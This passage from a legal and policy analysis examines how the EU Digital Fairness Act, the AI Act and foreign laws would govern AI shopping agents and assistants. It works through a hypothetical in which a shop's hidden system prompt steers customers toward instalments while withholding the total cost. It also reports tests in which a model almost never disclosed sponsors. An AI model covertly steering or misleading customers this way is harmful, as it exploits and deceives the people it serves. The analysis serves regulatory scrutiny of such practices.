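The genuine half-price offer that ends at midnight would still be a hard case, since the assistant makes it only once. If the company offers the discount only to users who are trying to save, Article 13 might apply. It forbids personalized prices that are reasonably likely to cause harm when the company knows with reasonable certainty that the customer is vulnerable or a minor. But a regulator would have to show that a tired adult with a savings plan is vulnerable. Otherwise it would have to rely on the general ban in Article 10 and persuade a court that choosing when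 to make the offer was manipulation.

The Commission could fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover for infringements that affect consumers across much of the EU. In cases that national authorities pursue together, each country would have to set its maximum fine at no less than 4 percent of the company's turnover in the member states concerned. For Wayfair, 6 percent would be about $720 million, compared with the £4.8 million it paid in Britain.

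Companies would have 12 months to comply after the regulation enters into force. The Science Media Center Germany, which collected the reactions in *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), cites a timetable under which the whole act would apply by 2030 at the latest.

### Free trials that end by themselves

Under the proposal, a company would have to remind customers when a free trial ends. A paid contract would begin only if the customer then expressly confirmed it. A naive subscriber who kept putting off the decision would lose nothing, because the trial would end by itself.

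Present bias should rarely cause people to lose a service they want to keep. By the same calculation as for cancelling, someone with a β of 0.7 who gains 3 units a month from a service would put off confirming only if doing so took more than 7 units of effort, and pressing a button takes much less.

Christoph Busch, a law professor at the University of Osnabrück, welcomes the rule but points out that it covers only free trials, so a company could avoid it by charging a symbolic €1 and letting the contract renew automatically. He is right to want this gap closed. In the newspaper experiment, a charge of €0.99 deterred far fewer readers than automatic renewal did, so a company that already uses automatic renewal would probably lose few additional customers by adding the charge.

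### Rules for agents that buy

Busch argued for special rules on AI agents more than a year before the proposal. According to MLex's *Regulate autonomous AI agents under EU Digital Fairness Act, research paper says* (2025), he warned that if the act ignored agents that buy for people, consumers could lack protection and companies selling such agents would not know which rules applied. Consumer law largely assumes that a person reads the terms and presses the button. *Paper Calls for Digital Fairness Act to Regulate Agentic AI* reports that Busch also wanted standard software connections through which agents could buy, cancel and withdraw from contracts, with confirmation built in. These could help people who put off cancelling, since asking an agent to do it takes little effort.

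The Commission responded with Article 26, which Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), an analysis by the law firm William Fry, describes in detail. The first time someone uses an agent, they would have to choose how much it may do alone:

- confirm every contract the agent proposes;
- confirm only contracts that meet criteria the user sets, such as those above a certain price;
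- let the agent conclude contracts without confirmation.

There would be no default. The user could change their choice at any time, and the company would have to send them a lasting record of it. Before asking for confirmation, the agent would have to give the user key information, including the price and the seller's identity. Users who let an agent act alone would keep all their consumer rights.

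A stricter rule applies when the company behind the agent is paid for proposing a contract or has a conflict of interest with the seller. The agent must then disclose this and get the user's confirmation, even if the user has told it to act alone. William Fry's lawyers conclude that an agent funded by subscriptions could buy independently, while one funded by commissions would have to ask each time. On that reading, Meta's Muse would have to ask before any purchase that earned Meta a fee, whereas OpenAI's Dots could often buy without asking. Busch says the disclosure duty should prevent agents from becoming "double agents", though he isn't entirely impartial, because the Commission's impact assessment draws on his work.

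This rule targets covert steering toward whoever pays. It does little about impatience, because the agent asks for confirmation at the moment of temptation. In the running example, a user with a β of 0.7 values the purchase at 1.6 and confirms it even if the agent discloses the commission.

The option to set criteria in advance could help more. A sophisticated user could tell the agent on Sunday to ask before any purchase above €10, or not to buy games at all. But the user can change the settings at any time, including at ten on Friday evening. Someone who gains 1.6 from the purchase will change them unless the effort of doing so outweighs that gain. If looser settings took effect only after a day, the enjoyment and the cost would both be in the future. The user would then value the purchase at −1.4 and leave the settings alone. The Commission could let users choose such a delay without imposing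 it on anyone.

### Assistants that only recommend

Article 26 covers a shopping assistant only if it meets Article 3's definition of an automated system, which is software that can act and make decisions with legal effects for its user, such as concluding contracts, without human intervention. The definition depends on what the system can do, not on how it works in a particular conversation. According to Dolejš, an agent remains covered even if the user approves every purchase, and the definition can include simple shopping tools that follow fixed rules. It applies to retailers' own assistants as well as independent agents.

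An assistant that can only recommend products doesn't meet this definition. The chatbots in Salvi and colleagues' bookshop experiment, for example, persuaded people to choose sponsored books but could not buy anything. A shop might avoid Article 26 by having its assistant fill a basket and letting the user press the payment button, although lawyers could dispute whether filling the basket is a decision with legal effects. The shop would still have to comply with Article 10 and the general ban on misleading customers.

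It is also unclear how the conflict-of-interest rule would work when a retailer's assistant recommends the retailer's own products. The retailer profits from every sale, so on a literal reading the assistant would always have to ask. A narrower reading would cover only payments and interests that a customer wouldn't expect, such as a manufacturer's payment for promoting its laptop.

Article 26 does not cover financial services, so it would not require an agent that arranges a loan to offer the three levels of confirmation or disclose its commission. This omission is serious because credit combines an immediate benefit with a later cost. Article 10 would provide some of the same protection, because the proposal would merge an existing rule on online contracts for financial services into the general ban on manipulative interfaces.

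### Objections to the proposal

Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the advocacy group European Digital Rights (EDRi), supports the list of banned designs but argues that the act leaves people to defend themselves against other practices. Under Article 17, for example, companies would mostly have to let users switch off features that encourage excessive use, including autoplay and certain AI interactions. The Commission considered having these features off by default but rejected this, partly because it would disrupt business models.

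Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*, also warns that one of the rules could become the new cookie banner, and Domínguez de Olazábal has the same fear about the off switches. Present bias supports their concern, since naive users may plan to switch a feature off and never do it. In February, EDRi's *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026) asked that features encouraging people to spend time or money stay off until the user turns them on. Procrastination would then protect users by leaving the features off, although people who enjoy them would have to find the setting.

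The proposal would also change who counts as vulnerable. It refers to disability, age, credulity, or a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair a person's judgment. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make anyone vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal is more critical, and stresses that exhaustion, loneliness or financial pressure can change how someone responds to a sales pitch. The new test covers more kinds of circumstances than the old one, but ordinary evening tiredness would probably not be grave enough to qualify.

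In APA-OTS's *Digital Fairness Act stellt Handel vor rechtlichen Systemwechsel* (2026), the German online retailers' association bevh complains that the Act's terms are vague and says companies would have to prove they did not know that an advertising audience included vulnerable people. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog reads the rules on personalized prices and advertising more narrowly, saying companies need not collect extra data to find out who is vulnerable. The retailers' complaint is reasonable for an advertisement shown to a million strangers, but less convincing for an assistant whose users have told it about their debts.

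In its impact assessment, the Commission favoured a ban on personalized advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities. That ban would help most here, but the proposed article on advertising covers only minors and sensitive data such as health information. In a policy brief from May, the DSA Observatory (2026) also proposed making it a breach of professional diligence to exploit a digital vulnerability or a company's informational advantage over its customers. That wording could cover a company that uses a user's savings plan to time an offer, even if the company says nothing false.

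The Commission could add new designs to the digital part of the blacklist without a new law, but not to the rest. Sibony and colleagues would extend this power to the whole list, because unfair practices also occur offline. Even the limited power would be useful for regulating assistants, since companies could invent new sales techniques faster than legislators can ban them.

The impact assessment estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including lost time. With about 450 million people in the EU, that is roughly €30 per person. This small average suggests that a law that requires significant harm to a person, as the AI Act usually does, would miss much of the problem.

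### Britain, the United States and China

Britain has no comparable law on AI agents. In March 2026, the CMA published guidance on how existing consumer law applies to them. A business is responsible for what its AI agent does, much as it is for what an employee does, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. The CMA advises businesses to tell customers about the agent where this matters, set it up to comply with the law, monitor it and fix problems quickly. The guidance adds no protection for impatient users beyond general consumer law.

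In the United States, the FTC ordered seven companies, including Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI's developer, to provide information about their companion chatbots in September 2025. It asked how they make money from users' engagement, among other things. The inquiry focused on children and teenagers. The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law, so the orders set no rules for shopping assistants.

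The AI AGENT Act, a bill before Congress, would require large platforms to let users' authorized agents do what the users could do themselves, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). This could let people choose an agent that earns nothing from their purchases, but a free agent with hidden commissions might attract more users.

A court case in the summer of 2026 also strengthened the legal position of independent agents. Amazon had obtained a preliminary order against Comet, a shopping agent from the AI company Perplexity. Lawyers at William Fry report that an appeals court lifted the order, holding that under the federal computer fraud law, the person who directs the agent is the one who accesses Amazon's systems. The ruling concerned access to a website and did not settle what duties an agent has to its user.

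State laws are more specific, but few concern shopping. California's companion chatbot law, in force since January 2026, requires safety procedures for users at risk of suicide and regular reminders for minors to take a break. It excludes bots that a business uses only for customer service. Maine requires a business to disclose that a chatbot is not human if a reasonable customer might be misled, but this disclosure doesn't reveal any hidden instructions the chatbot has been given.

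Utah's law on mental health chatbots comes closer to addressing covert steering. If a chatbot promotes a product during a conversation, it must identify the advertisement and disclose any sponsorship. The company also may not use what the user has said to choose or personalize advertisements. This gives some protection to a user who tells the chatbot that they spend money when they are lonely, but the law doesn't cover the same disclosure to a shop's AI assistant.

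China's rules on humanlike AI services took effect in July 2026. They cover services that imitate a human personality and interact with users emotionally, and they prohibit emotional manipulation that leads users to unreasonable decisions. This prohibition comes closer than most Western chatbot laws to banning pressure to spend impulsively. However, the rules exclude customer service bots and similar tools that don't keep up an emotional relationship. They also don't define "unreasonable" in terms of the user's own plans, so an official could apply the term to a purchase the user had wanted for months.

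### A hidden prompt that favours instalments

Suppose an electronics shop in the EU rents a model for its assistant. In a hidden system prompt, the shop instructs the assistant to recommend instalments, quote the monthly payment, and give the total only if the customer asks. A lender pays the shop a commission of 4 percent of the purchase price for each instalment plan. A customer asks about a €600 tablet, and the assistant recommends paying €55 a month for a year. The customer pays €660 in total, and the shop earns €24 from the lender.

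The customer may have accepted because of present bias, or because they didn't multiply 55 by 12. The second explanation is simpler and would make a regulator's case much easier. The table shows what the regulator would have to prove under each set of rules.

| Rule | What the regulator must prove | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, manipulation | A manipulative or deceptive technique, a distorted decision and significant harm | Weak, since the extra cost is €60 |
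| AI Act, vulnerability | Exploitation of age, disability or social or economic situation, a distorted decision and significant harm | Weak, unless the shop targets people in serious financial trouble |
| Consumer law on misleading omissions | The assistant left out important information, which was likely to change an average customer's decision | Strong |
| Consumer credit law | The offer lacked a required warning or cost figure | Strong |
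| Proposed Article 10 | The interface was likely to deceive or manipulate customers, or distort their behaviour | Strong, if it becomes law |
| Proposed Article 26 | The assistant could conclude contracts and did not disclose a payment | Weak, because the exclusion of financial services probably covers the loan |

If the shop rewrites the prompt so that the assistant still recommends instalments first but states the total, the warning and the commission in the same reply, the case for misleading omissions disappears, along with most of the credit case. Customers who are short of cash today may still accept instalments for a purchase they would have refused if they had considered it a month earlier. To pursue the shop for this, a regulator would need to interpret Article 10 or professional diligence broadly and show that the assistant used customers' impatience.

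That evidence could come from the shop's logs and the timing test described earlier, in which the same tablet and payment plan start either today or next month. If the assistant recommends instalments equally often for both dates, the regulator should treat the case as steering users toward the lender's product, not as exploiting their impatience. But no current law makes the result of such a test decisive.

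### Deployer or provider

The shop is the obvious defendant because it wrote the instruction, sold the tablet and earned the commission. It is unlikely to escape liability by blaming the assistant. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay a customer about C$812 after its chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Utah law bars a similar defence in consumer cases, and since January 2026 California has barred companies that develop, modify or use AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

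A regulator could also pursue the lender if the lender helped write the prompt or knew how the shop was selling its loans. A commission alone would be weaker evidence against the lender, since lenders often pay shops for referring customers.

The model provider is a less likely target, because it did not choose the instruction or receive the commission. But the AI Act applies to companies that supply prohibited systems as well as those that use them. In its guidelines, the European Commission expects providers of general-purpose systems to take reasonable steps against foreseeable manipulation and misuse. A provider that blocked obvious requests to deceive customers would be in a better position than one that advertised its model as good at overcoming customers' hesitation.

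Under the AI Act, a company is a provider if it develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name. A shop that builds an assistant on a rented model and gives it the shop's brand may therefore be both provider and deployer of the assistant, while the company that trained the model is the provider of the model. Article 5's ban covers both supply and use, so it applies to the shop in either role.

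American law on providers is less settled. In 2024, the FTC brought a case against Rytr, an AI writing service whose customers could generate detailed but false reviews. The FTC argued Rytr had supplied the means for others to deceive consumers. In December 2025, it set aside its order against Rytr, partly because it thought the order burdened AI innovation. The reversal suggests that, for now, the FTC would hesitate to pursue a model provider merely because a shop could misuse the provider's model.

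Responsibility is harder to divide when the model misleads users without being instructed to. In Wu and colleagues' tests, Claude 4.5 Opus almost never disclosed a sponsor, although nothing in the system prompt told it to conceal one. If a shop's assistant did this, the shop would still be liable to its customers, since consumer law on misleading omissions doesn't generally require intent. The shop might then try to recover its losses from the model's provider under their contract. A company that both trains the model and runs the assistant, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, has no separate provider to claim against.

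Customers who want compensation from the model provider face further obstacles in Europe. The EU's new product liability rules apply to products, including software, sold from December 9, 2026. They cover injury, damaged property and lost data, but not a purely financial loss such as an expensive loan. In 2025, the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability. A customer who paid €60 for unwanted credit would usually have to claim from the shop or the lender. Few people would sue over that amount, so most cases will depend on regulators and consumer organizations.

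Finally, the shop could remove the instruction and fine-tune the model to favour instalments. The legal position would be much the same, because the AI Act covers systems that have the effect of distorting behaviour as well as those intended to, and consumer law depends mainly on what the customer saw. But the regulator would no longer have the instruction as evidence. It would have to demand the training data and rewards, or show from many conversations that the assistant recommended credit more often than the model did before fine-tuning.
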